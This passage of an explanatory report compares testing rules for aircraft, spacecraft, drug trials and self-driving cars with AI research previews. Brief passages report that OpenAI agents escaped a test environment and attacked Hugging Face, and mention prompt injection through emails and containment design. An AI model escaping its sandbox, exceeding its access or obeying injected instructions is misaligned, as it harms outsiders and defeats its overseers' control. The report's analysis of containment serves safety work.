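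The FAA estimates flight hours from a voluntary survey of owners, so even accident rates per hour are approximate. Amateur-built aircraft should also be compared with aircraft used for similar flying, because an airliner-sized business jet with two professional pilots is a poor standard for a two-seat aircraft on a weekend trip. The NTSB made that comparison and still found that amateur-built aircraft had a disproportionate number of accidents, especially fatal ones. In 2025 the FAA still described their accident rates as historically higher than those of factory-built light-sport aircraft, according to Flying's *FAA Finalizes Major Overhaul of Light Sport Aircraft Rules*.

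AI companies seldom publish task counts. Those counts would also have to separate kinds of activity, because a million web searches and a million bank transfers carry very different risks.

### Selling seats to space

By contrast, US law allows a company with an FAA launch licence to sell seats on a spacecraft that no authority has certified as safe for passengers.

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred the FAA from making most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. This "learning period" was supposed to give companies time to gain experience before the FAA wrote rules. The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or come close to doing so. Otherwise, the law relies on informed consent. The company must tell passengers in writing what the risks are, what the vehicle's safety record is, and that the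 government has not certified it as safe. Passengers must agree in writing to fly.

The learning period was due to end in December 2012. Congress extended it to October 2015, then to October 2023, and then several more times for short periods. In May 2024, Congress extended it to 1 January 2028.

Congress had a reasonable case for waiting. In 2004 the FAA had almost no experience on which to base detailed rules, and writing them then might have forced companies to use designs that turned out to be inferior. Paying passengers didn't begin flying regularly on private suborbital craft until 2021, so regulators learned little about carrying them in the first 17 years. But Congress kept choosing end dates without saying how much experience would be enough. It could have ended the period after a given number of passenger flights, which would have allowed for delays without repeated negotiation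 over when it should end.

Passengers' consent is also less informed than it seems when a vehicle has rarely flown. By the formula used earlier for rare faults, a vehicle with a 10% chance of a fatal accident on each flight would have about a 4% chance of completing 30 flights without one. So even after 30 flights without a fatal accident, a passenger can't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten on the next flight. The company may know more from its engineering tests, but the passenger has to trust its account of them, as OceanGate's customers did before boarding Titan.

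The public on the ground has much stronger protection. For a licensed launch, the FAA generally limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to one per 10,000 launches. Passengers don't count towards this limit.

The clearest example of this difference is the crash of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket-powered craft that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic. It broke up over the Mojave Desert on 31 October 2014. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, had unlocked its movable tail too early, and the force of the air swung the tail upwards and tore the craft apart. Alsbury died and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was seriously injured. The wreckage fell in the desert without hurting anyone on the ground.

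The NTSB blamed Scaled Composites for failing to protect against a single human error that could destroy the craft. It also criticised the FAA, which had waived some of its requirements for analysing the dangers of human error. FAA managers had filtered out some of their staff's technical questions because the questions seemed to concern the flight's success rather than public safety.

The two men were professional test pilots flying under an experimental permit, which doesn't allow paying passengers, so the accident didn't test the rules on carrying them. But it shows how a regulator can protect the public from a vehicle while leaving its crew in fatal danger. The FAA's rules for experimental aircraft have the same weakness. A test area protects the people below, and the payment ban keeps customers off the aircraft, but neither makes the flight much safer for those on board, though they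 can at least decide whether to go. A year after the accident, Congress extended the learning period by eight years.

### What could replace a test area in software

A test area works for aircraft because distance limits the damage. A prototype can't fly further than its fuel allows, and if it breaks up, the pieces land fairly close to its path. An AI agent running on a computer in Nevada can reach a server in Paris as easily as one in the next room. A test area for the agent would have to be a list of the computers, accounts and people it can affect.

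The closest equivalent to open water would be simulated websites on a network with no connection to the internet. A developer could then add real websites whose owners had agreed to the test, email accounts created for it, and a bank account holding only the money the developer was willing to lose. This would protect bystanders better than limiting the number of users, because a preview with 1,000 users can reach up to 500,000 bystanders if each agent can email 500 people outside the test.

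The FAA's rules for suborbital rockets can restrict where a rocket might come down, which is more useful than restricting only where it flies. According to eCFR, an experimental permit can include an "exclusion area" that the rocket's "instantaneous impact point" may not cross. This point is roughly where the rocket would land if its engine stopped at that moment. The rocket may be flying over empty desert while its impact point is already moving towards a town.

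A developer could ask the same question about an agent by considering what it could reach if it stopped following instructions now. The answer depends on its connections and passwords, not on the task it has been given. Checking the connection before Anthropic's hacking tests would have shown that Claude could reach the internet, whatever it had been told.

That check wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI's agents, which found their own way out. An aircraft may drift out of its test area, but it doesn't look for weaknesses in the boundary. Developers would therefore need to attack the boundary themselves before the test, using tools at least as capable as the agent being tested. They might still miss a weakness, so they would need to monitor the test too.

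Deciding when an agent can leave the area would be harder still. Test pilots can work up to an aircraft's maximum speed in small steps, and the suborbital rules use the term "envelope expansion" for flight beyond the speeds, altitudes and other levels a company has already verified. A developer could similarly let an agent only read emails at first, then draft them, then send them. But an agent that reads a thousand emails safely may still obey a malicious instruction in the next one, and a new model in the same product may behave differently from the one the developer tested. The steps would still limit the harm each failure could do, even though they couldn't establish that the agent was safe in every situation.

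## Experimental medicines and devices: permission to test on people

A drug company can't find out how a drug affects people without giving it to some of them, whereas a prototype aircraft can be tested in an area kept clear of other people. US rules therefore control how many people take an unapproved drug, how much they take, and what the company may earn from it.

### From the laboratory to several thousand patients

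The drug trial rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) define an experiment as any use of a drug in people except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. A company can't escape the rules by saying it wants to treat people rather than study them, because the definition depends on the drug's legal status, not on anyone's purpose. AI law would struggle to copy this definition because no authority approves chatbots for sale, so lack of approval doesn't distinguish a preview from any other chatbot.

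Before a trial, the company, known as the sponsor, must file an investigational new drug application (IND) that includes a protocol for each study. The protocol gives the study's purpose, who may join and roughly how many, any comparison group, the highest dose, how long each person will take the drug, and how doctors will watch for harm. The sponsor also needs the ethics board's approval and, except in some emergency research, the subjects' informed consent. It must wait 30 days after the FDA receives the IND before starting the trial, unless the FDA lets it start sooner.

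Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, who take increasing doses to show how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, and what its common short-term risks are, in at most several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and provides most of the evidence for an approval decision. A sponsor that wants to raise the dose or add many more subjects than planned must normally notify the FDA and get the ethics board's approval first. ChatGPT gained an average of more than 8,000 users an hour in its first five days, more than most phase 3 trials enrol in total.

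The FDA can block or stop a trial with an order called a clinical hold, for example if subjects face an unreasonable and significant risk or the doctors running the trial aren't qualified. During a hold, nobody new may join the trial, and people already taking the drug should normally stop. The FDA can also put a phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its design is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test to Japan's whaling, but the FDA can apply its test before the trial starts.

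If a subject dies or nearly dies from an unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor has seven days to tell the FDA. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, and it must also warn every doctor testing the drug. The 15-day rule also covers results that suggest a danger in animal studies or in trials run by others.

### Advertising and charging

An experimental drug must carry the words "Caution: New Drug" and a statement that federal law limits it to investigational use. The sponsor may publish its findings but may not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use it is studying, sell it commercially, or test the market for it. The sponsor also may not drag out a trial once it appears to have enough data to apply for approval. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to explain what it still needed to learn from ChatGPT's free "research preview"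 in the months after it began selling a subscription.

Sponsors can charge trial subjects only with the FDA's written permission. To get it, they must show that the drug could offer a significant advantage over existing products, that the trial's data are essential, and that they couldn't run the trial without charging because the drug is extraordinarily expensive to supply. They may recover only direct costs, such as ingredients and shipping, and not research and development costs. An independent accountant must approve the figures.

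OpenAI offered the Operator preview only to people who paid $200 a month for a subscription that included other products. Under the drug rules, it would have had to separate the cost of running Operator from everything else. A company might well persuade a regulator that running a large model is expensive, but it couldn't use fees from a preview to pay for training the next model.

Device trials follow separate FDA rules (part 812), which depend more on risk. A trial of a device that poses a significant risk, such as a heart implant, needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board. A trial of a lower-risk device needs only the ethics board's approval.

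Part 812 also exempts consumer preference testing if the test isn't meant to establish safety or effectiveness and doesn't put subjects at risk. These conditions would distinguish between AI previews quite well. A trial of whether users like a chatbot's new voice would probably be exempt. Anthropic's browser pilot would not be, because the company was studying the tool's safety and the testers could have lost their emails.

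### How often volunteers come to harm

Healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials have nothing to gain medically, so these trials are a hard test of the safeguards. *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants* is a systematic review of 475 such trials, published between 2008 and 2012, with 27,185 participants. At least three-quarters of the trials had no serious adverse events, meaning roughly those that kill, threaten life, disable or put someone in hospital. Mild or moderate events were common, with a median of 1,147 per 1,000 participants, or slightly more than one each.

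Other studies found similar results. One published in *The BMJ* found three serious events per 1,000 participants, according to Penn Today, and half of the 34 events had no link to the drug or the trial's procedures. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 trials with 3,194 participants at one unit in Leeds, England, between 2016 and 2021. It counted 15 serious events, or nearly five per 1,000. The company that runs the unit, which has an interest in reassuring volunteers, helped write the analysis.

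The Leeds analysis also shows why trials need a comparison group. Participants reported 5,051 adverse events, about 90% of them mild, and the mix of mild, moderate and severe events was similar among people who took a placebo, a treatment with no drug in it. People get headaches without taking a drug, particularly when they are living in a research unit and a nurse regularly asks how they feel. Without the placebo group, the researchers might have attributed too many of these events to the drugs.

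These figures probably understate some risks. The systematic review included only published trials, and a median doesn't show how bad the worst trial was. Some people also volunteer repeatedly for the money. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about the risk they accumulate, which ethics boards can't assess while they review one study at a time.

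### London, 2006

In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London took TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat immune diseases and cancer. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger. Within minutes of the first infusion, the volunteers began to suffer a "cytokine storm", a violent immune reaction, and all six went into intensive care with several organs failing.

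The trial's staff left too little time between volunteers to see how each one reacted. Attarwala (2010) writes in *TGN1412* that the first man was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug. TeGenero had mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm in its brochure for the trial's doctors. If the staff had treated one man and waited even a few hours, they would probably have harmed only him.

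A British expert group under Gordon Duff concluded that the animal studies hadn't predicted a safe dose for people, even though TeGenero had met the regulatory requirements. It recommended treating volunteers one at a time, with time to observe each. It also proposed basing the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, rather than on a dose that hadn't hurt animals, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). European regulators then drafted guidance on first human trials of potentially high-risk drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *'First-in-man' clinical trials guideline released for public consultation* explains that such guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from it must justify its approach.

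### Rennes, 2016

Ten years later, the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, for the Portuguese drug company Bial. The drug blocked an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like chemical the body makes, and Bial hoped it would relieve pain. On 10 January 2016, a volunteer taking 50 mg a day went into hospital, and he later died there. Five other volunteers went into hospital after him.

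Two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), found in *Enquete sur des incidents graves* that the French regulator had authorised the trial lawfully and that the trial's design broke no rule. They mainly criticised what Biotrial did after the first man fell ill. The next morning, its staff gave the other five volunteers (Hawkes, 2016, *French drug trial had three major failings, says initial report*) their sixth dose without asking the hospital how he was. Nobody told the volunteers what had happened or asked whether they still consented, though French law required it. Bial and Biotrial didn't inform the regulator until 14 January.

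The design had weaknesses too. Bial and Biotrial had raised the daily dose from 20 mg to 50 mg without waiting for measurements of how the 20 mg group's bodies had handled the drug. The protocol suspended further increases if at least half a group suffered "severe" events, meaning ones that prevented normal daily activities. It set no such threshold for "serious" events, such as going into hospital, and had no rule for stopping doses within a group, so a volunteer could be critically ill without the protocol requiring any change to dosing.

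ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which the French regulator commissioned from outside experts, raises a further doubt about the dose. Animal data had suggested that it would take 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely in people. In the volunteers, 5 mg blocked almost all of it, and the 50 mg group took ten times that. The extra drug could do little more to that enzyme, but it could start to affect others, and Bial had tested it against far fewer of those than Pfizer had for a similar drug.

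The guidance that followed TGN1412 focused on potentially high-risk drugs, and neither Bial nor the French regulator had judged BIA 10-2474 to be one. Extra safeguards that depend on a developer's estimate of the risk are likely to be missing when the developer has underestimated it. AI companies that use their own assessments to decide how cautiously to release a model have the same problem.

The French health minister adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations and ordered inspections of every authorised trial centre, according to the French Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Consequences of the serious accident which occurred in Rennes* (2016). Europe's guidance changed again in 2017. The European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* describes new advice on stopping rules and on reviewing data as they arrive. The revision also covers giving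 one person the drug before the rest of the group and spacing out volunteers in trials of repeated doses. It took effect in February 2018, according to *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*.

Spacing works only if the interval is longer than the time the harm takes to appear. A few hours would have been enough in London, but in Rennes the first man became ill only after several daily doses. In an earlier US trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, the first patient fell ill in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the trial at once, but Attarwala reports that seven more patients developed severe liver damage, of whom five died and two needed transplants. The harm had not appeared in a pilot study of 43 patients because the study lasted no more than four weeks.

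After the death in Rennes, the FDA suspended trials of every drug that worked in the same way, including those of companies unconnected to Bial. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports that one trial of a social anxiety treatment stopped from January to December 2016. US and European regulators eventually concluded that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474, and hundreds of people had taken similar drugs without such effects, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The suspension delayed research on drugs that turned out not to share the fault, but nobody could have known that in January. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, Anthropic chose to stop its own hacking tests and search its records, but other companies could have carried on.

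### Taking an unapproved drug outside a trial

Some patients are too ill to wait for approval and can't join a trial. Under expanded access, the FDA can let them have an experimental drug if they have a serious or life-threatening condition and no comparable treatment. An ethics board normally reviews the request as well. The manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, and may charge for it only if doing so won't interfere with developing the drug for approval. Permission to charge lasts up to a year at a time.

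The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening diseases bypass the FDA and the ethics board to try an experimental drug. Patients must have tried the approved treatments, be unable to join a suitable trial, and give written consent. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, still be in active development, and not be on an FDA clinical hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*.

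The Act doesn't require manufacturers to supply drugs, though. The FDA already approved nearly all expanded access requests, so patients who couldn't get a drug were more often waiting for the company than for the government. Manufacturers that supply drugs under the Act must send the FDA an annual summary.

The Act also limits how the FDA can use these patients' outcomes when it reviews the drug. Otherwise, companies might refuse to supply very ill people for fear that a death would count against approval. This trade-off is sensible for a dying patient, but it puts access ahead of learning. AI companies justify research previews by what they learn from them, so they can't use the same argument without abandoning that justification.

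"Research use only" products are a closer parallel. A drug intended solely for research in test tubes or laboratory animals is exempt from the IND rules if the seller labels it as not for use in people and takes care to check that the buyer does such research. Some websites put similar words on vials of peptides (short chains of amino acids, a class that includes several popular weight-loss drugs) and sell them to anyone who orders them.

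In December 2024 the FDA published warning letters to several of these sellers, including Summit Research Peptides and Swisschems. Their products included semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, and retatrutide, which no regulator had then approved. The sellers labeled them "research" and "not for human consumption", but the FDA cited marketing on their websites as evidence that they intended people to take the drugs. Under US law, a product's intended use depends on all such evidence, not just its label.

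These sellers were not exempt, but the label could still help them, as the term "mission specialist" had helped OceanGate. They could cite it to payment companies and cautious customers, and the FDA had to gather evidence about each website before it could act. Their customers had no protocol, no doctor watching for side effects, and no assurance of what was in the vial.

An AI company that calls a public release a research preview is more honest than this, because it openly invites people to use the product. It also isn't avoiding an approval process like the one for drugs, since none applies to it.

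### Why companies can experiment on their users

The main US rules on human research usually don't apply when a company tries an unfinished chatbot on a million people, even though many of those people might call it an experiment. The Common Rule, which many federal agencies share, covers research that those agencies conduct or fund. The FDA's rules on consent and ethics boards apply regardless of who funds a study, but only if it tests a product that the FDA regulates. Neither set of rules covers a company that tests a general-purpose chatbot with its own money.

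A Facebook experiment shows how wide this gap is. For a week in January 2012, the company changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw, without asking them first, to find out whether the posts affected their mood. The effect was tiny, but many people were angry when a scientific journal published the results in 2014. Researchers at Cornell University had worked on the study, but the university's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review their work because Facebook had collected the data and the Cornell researchers saw only the results. The journal published a note of concern about consent, while accepting that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

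The Common Rule would probably apply to an AI company's study if a federal grant paid for it, and might apply if university researchers interacted directly with users or handled data that identified them. If the company claimed that its chatbot could diagnose heart disease, the chatbot could be a medical device, and the FDA would then regulate a trial of it. Maryland requires all research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal protections, whoever funds it.

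Even then, the Common Rule covers only a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company can say it only wants to improve its own product. This gives companies an odd incentive to avoid controlled, published studies. A company looks like a researcher if it gives a new feature to a random half of its users, compares the two groups and publishes the result. If it gives the feature to everyone and publishes nothing, it exposes twice as many people and learns less, but it looks like an ordinary business.

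### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most previews lack the stated question and endpoint that a court applying the whaling test would look for. They also lack a comparison group, which is especially hard to excuse because software companies can create one far more cheaply than drug companies can. Among 100 million users of a chatbot, some will have a mental health crisis in any given week. Counting those cases won't show whether the chatbot caused any of them, but comparing users who randomly received a new version with users who kept the old one might.

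In a phase 1 drug trial, a sponsor can change parts of the design that don't affect critical safety checks and mention the changes in its next annual report. A sponsor can also act immediately to remove an urgent danger and inform the FDA afterwards. AI companies can object that a drug stays the same during a trial, whereas they may change a model every week and couldn't repair faults quickly if each change needed a new application and a 30-day wait. An AI regulator could make similar exceptions, letting companies fix security holes at once but requiring notice before an agent gained access to bank accounts. Retraining would be harder to classify, since nobody can be sure in advance which of a model's behaviors it will alter.

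A more serious difference is that drugs seldom harm people who don't take them. The trial rules define a subject as someone who receives the drug or belongs to the comparison group, and the FDA reviews applications mainly to protect those subjects' safety and rights. The part of the application that extends furthest beyond the subjects is an environmental assessment, and sponsors can often claim an exclusion from it. That is reasonable for a tablet. But OpenAI's test of its agents' hacking skills had no human subjects, so an ethics board that checked for subjects' consent would not have protected Hugging Face.

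## Autonomous vehicles: testing on public roads

Testing a self-driving car on public roads puts strangers at risk from the first mile, because the car has to show that it can cope with pedestrians by driving near them. A prototype aircraft can first be flown over open water, and an experimental drug mostly harms the people who take it. In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and the states regulate who may drive them and where. Self-driving software doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is part of the vehicle and also drives it.

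### Federal exemptions and crash reports

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. No standard covers how well software drives, so a company that adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary car, and keeps the steering wheel and pedals, normally needs no federal permission to test it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, grew this way. A company needs an exemption only if the vehicle's equipment doesn't meet a standard.

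In December 2015, Congress created the loosest exemption. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer may put non-compliant vehicles on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation" if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. The clause doesn't limit the number of vehicles or the length of testing, and it requires no reports. But it is open only to companies that had sold certified vehicles in the United States before it became law. General Motors therefore qualifies and most robotaxi start-ups don't, although a long record of building conventional cars is weak evidence that a company can write safe driving software.

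Other companies can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption for research or demonstrations, which the agency can grant on whatever terms it considers necessary. For years, NHTSA gave these exemptions only to imported vehicles, under rules known as part 591. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that more than 460 imported automated vehicles received exemptions from 2016 through 2025, in over 360 projects. In April 2025 the agency opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States.

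A company that wants to sell non-compliant vehicles, or charge for rides in them, needs an exemption under part 555. NHTSA must invite public comment before deciding. An applicant can qualify by showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years, can be renewed, and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

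Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. Before that, it often learned of them from the news. From mid-June to the end of 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. Nobody can calculate crash rates from these counts, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drove. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up questions to companies about these reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

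NHTSA is rewriting several standards so that vehicles without manual controls would no longer need exemptions from them. In March 2026 it began work on the first performance standards for driving software, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for them. Until those standards are finished, companies can put driving software on the road without a federal standard for how well it must drive.

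Congress has been considering a different approach. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would require a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, but manufacturers could certify their own, according to Smart Cities Dive. States could not regulate vehicles with a safety case on file. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* reports that a House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, with Democrats objecting to the limits on states. A separate draft would raise the part 555 cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Supporters hoped to attach the vehicle measures to a large transportation bill, which campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon in mid-November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Bills not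 passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

### Zoox, from free rides to fares

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a four-seat vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 Zoox certified that the vehicle met the federal standards, and NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2023. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025 as part of an agreement that gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, according to *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*.

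Zoox wanted "to evaluate and learn from early rider experience", much as OpenAI had wanted to learn from ChatGPT's users. NHTSA (2025) allowed this under 28 conditions. Zoox could carry the public only on listed roads in two Californian cities and the county around Las Vegas, and not in heavy rain or fog. It could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met NHTSA to discuss the results. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty, ready to stop any vehicle. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury, and every month it had to report how far each vehicle had driven, the figure missing from the national crash reports.

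NHTSA's terms also barred Zoox from charging fares. Zoox had offered in its application to forgo them, though it pointed out that the statute doesn't expressly forbid commercial activity.

Passengers had to be told before boarding that they were joining a demonstration. Other road users could find out only from press releases, community outreach and a label on the vehicle. As under Article 60a of the EU AI Act, nobody had to ask for their consent.

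Zoox's demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026. Zoox would then have had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles or would keep them off public roads, which would have prevented it from turning a test fleet into a product without public notice. Instead, a two-year part 555 exemption took effect on 31 July. NHTSA also issued a rule allowing such exemptions to cover vehicles built before the exemption was granted, so Zoox could use its 105 demonstration vehicles for paid service. The test became a business only after a public application, a comment period and a published decision.

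However, NHTSA had no standard for deciding whether Zoox's software brakes when it should, although it could check whether the vehicle stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that "there are no performance requirements" for software that replaces a human driver, and that it can't demand a higher level of safety when granting an exemption. NHTSA did keep some control over operations. It will issue "operational authorizations" that it can widen as the technology matures, and Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops (NHTSA, 2026).

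Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). In late November it was still running an early rider programme in San Francisco, and *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that only employees and their families and friends could ride in the company's newest Californian market. The federal exemption covers the vehicle, but Zoox also needs California's permission to charge for rides there.

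### California's steps

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means letting the public use the vehicles outside a test. A company must first show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages, through insurance or otherwise. Its safety drivers must be trained and ready to take over. To test without them, it must have a link to remote staff, a plan for dealing with the police and fire services, and a description of the conditions the vehicle can handle. It must report every collision within ten days.

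Carrying passengers requires further permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which distinguishes pilots from full service. A company can't charge for rides during a pilot, so it needs deployment permits from both agencies to run a paid driverless taxi, and either agency can stop it.

For years the DMV also required testers to publish how often a human had to take over. These numbers were easy to misread because a company that tested on quiet suburban roads would look better than one that tested in central San Francisco. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum distance for each testing stage, 50,000 miles for cars. By the formula used earlier for rare faults, a test of that length has a 95% chance of revealing a failure that happens about once every 17,000 miles. Road deaths in the US happen about once every 80 million miles driven, so a minimum this short can keep a crude system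 from advancing but can't show that a good one is safer than a human driver.

### Tempe, 2018

In December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel and monitored the car. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Arizona didn't review companies' safety plans before they tested cars with a driver.

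On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

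The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act instead. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. OpenAI likewise turned off safeguards for the tests that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies had a technical reason for doing so, but neither had an adequate replacement.

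The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had no safety division and rarely checked the recordings of its drivers. Five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor and recommended that the state require each company to submit a safety plan and have experts review it.

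Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. That outcome put the criminal blame on the person with the least control over the test's design. A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, since California also allowed one safety driver per car and did not inspect braking software. But a regulator that asked for a safety plan could have noticed that Uber didn't have one.

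### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, completed all of California's permit steps. In August 2023 it won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

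The next day Cruise met officials from several agencies. The DMV later complained that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Staff had planned to show the video without comment, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the missing part. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Federal prosecutors were more critical of Cruise's written crash report, which also left out the dragging.

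On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

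Those three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise before abandoning the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. The case supports making permission to test easy to withdraw, but officials decided to withdraw it after comparing what Cruise had told different agencies. A single regulator with no second source might have taken longer to find the gap in Cruise's account.

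### Tesla's customers as testers

Tesla tested its software mostly in customers' cars, with no employees on board. In October 2020 it gave a few customers "Full Self-Driving Beta", which steers, brakes and turns on city streets while the owner supervises. By late 2022 anyone in North America who had paid for the feature could use it.

California's testing rules cover vehicles that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Tesla told the DMV that its feature always needed an attentive driver and was therefore driver assistance. Uber had made much the same argument and lost, but Uber was openly developing a driverless car, while Tesla said that the feature it was releasing would remain driver assistance. This had the perverse result that a company testing with trained, paid drivers needed a permit and had to report its collisions to the state, while one that gave unfinished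 software to hundreds of thousands of untrained customers had to do neither, although the Tempe crash had shown that even a professional can stop paying attention.

In January 2022, after seeing videos of dangerous driving, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position. It ultimately acted on Tesla's advertising rather than its testing, accusing the company that July of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding against Tesla but delayed suspending the company's licence to sell cars to give Tesla time to correct its marketing. The DMV announced in February 2026 that Tesla had done so, and Tesla then sued to overturn the finding.

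Federal regulators had more control over the software, because a recall doesn't depend on whether a product counts as a test. In February 2023 Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars with the beta after NHTSA found that the software could roll through stop signs or go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update. In 2024 it replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the software's name, but NHTSA still opened an investigation that October after crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. It opened another in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports of traffic violations such as running red lights.

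Courts have also begun to consider harm to bystanders. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida while its driver reached for a dropped phone, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. Autopilot was an older feature, but Tesla called its steering function a beta too. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Benavides Leon had not agreed to the use of a beta system around her, and a warning to the driver to pay attention could not protect her once he was distracted.

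### What the crash rates show

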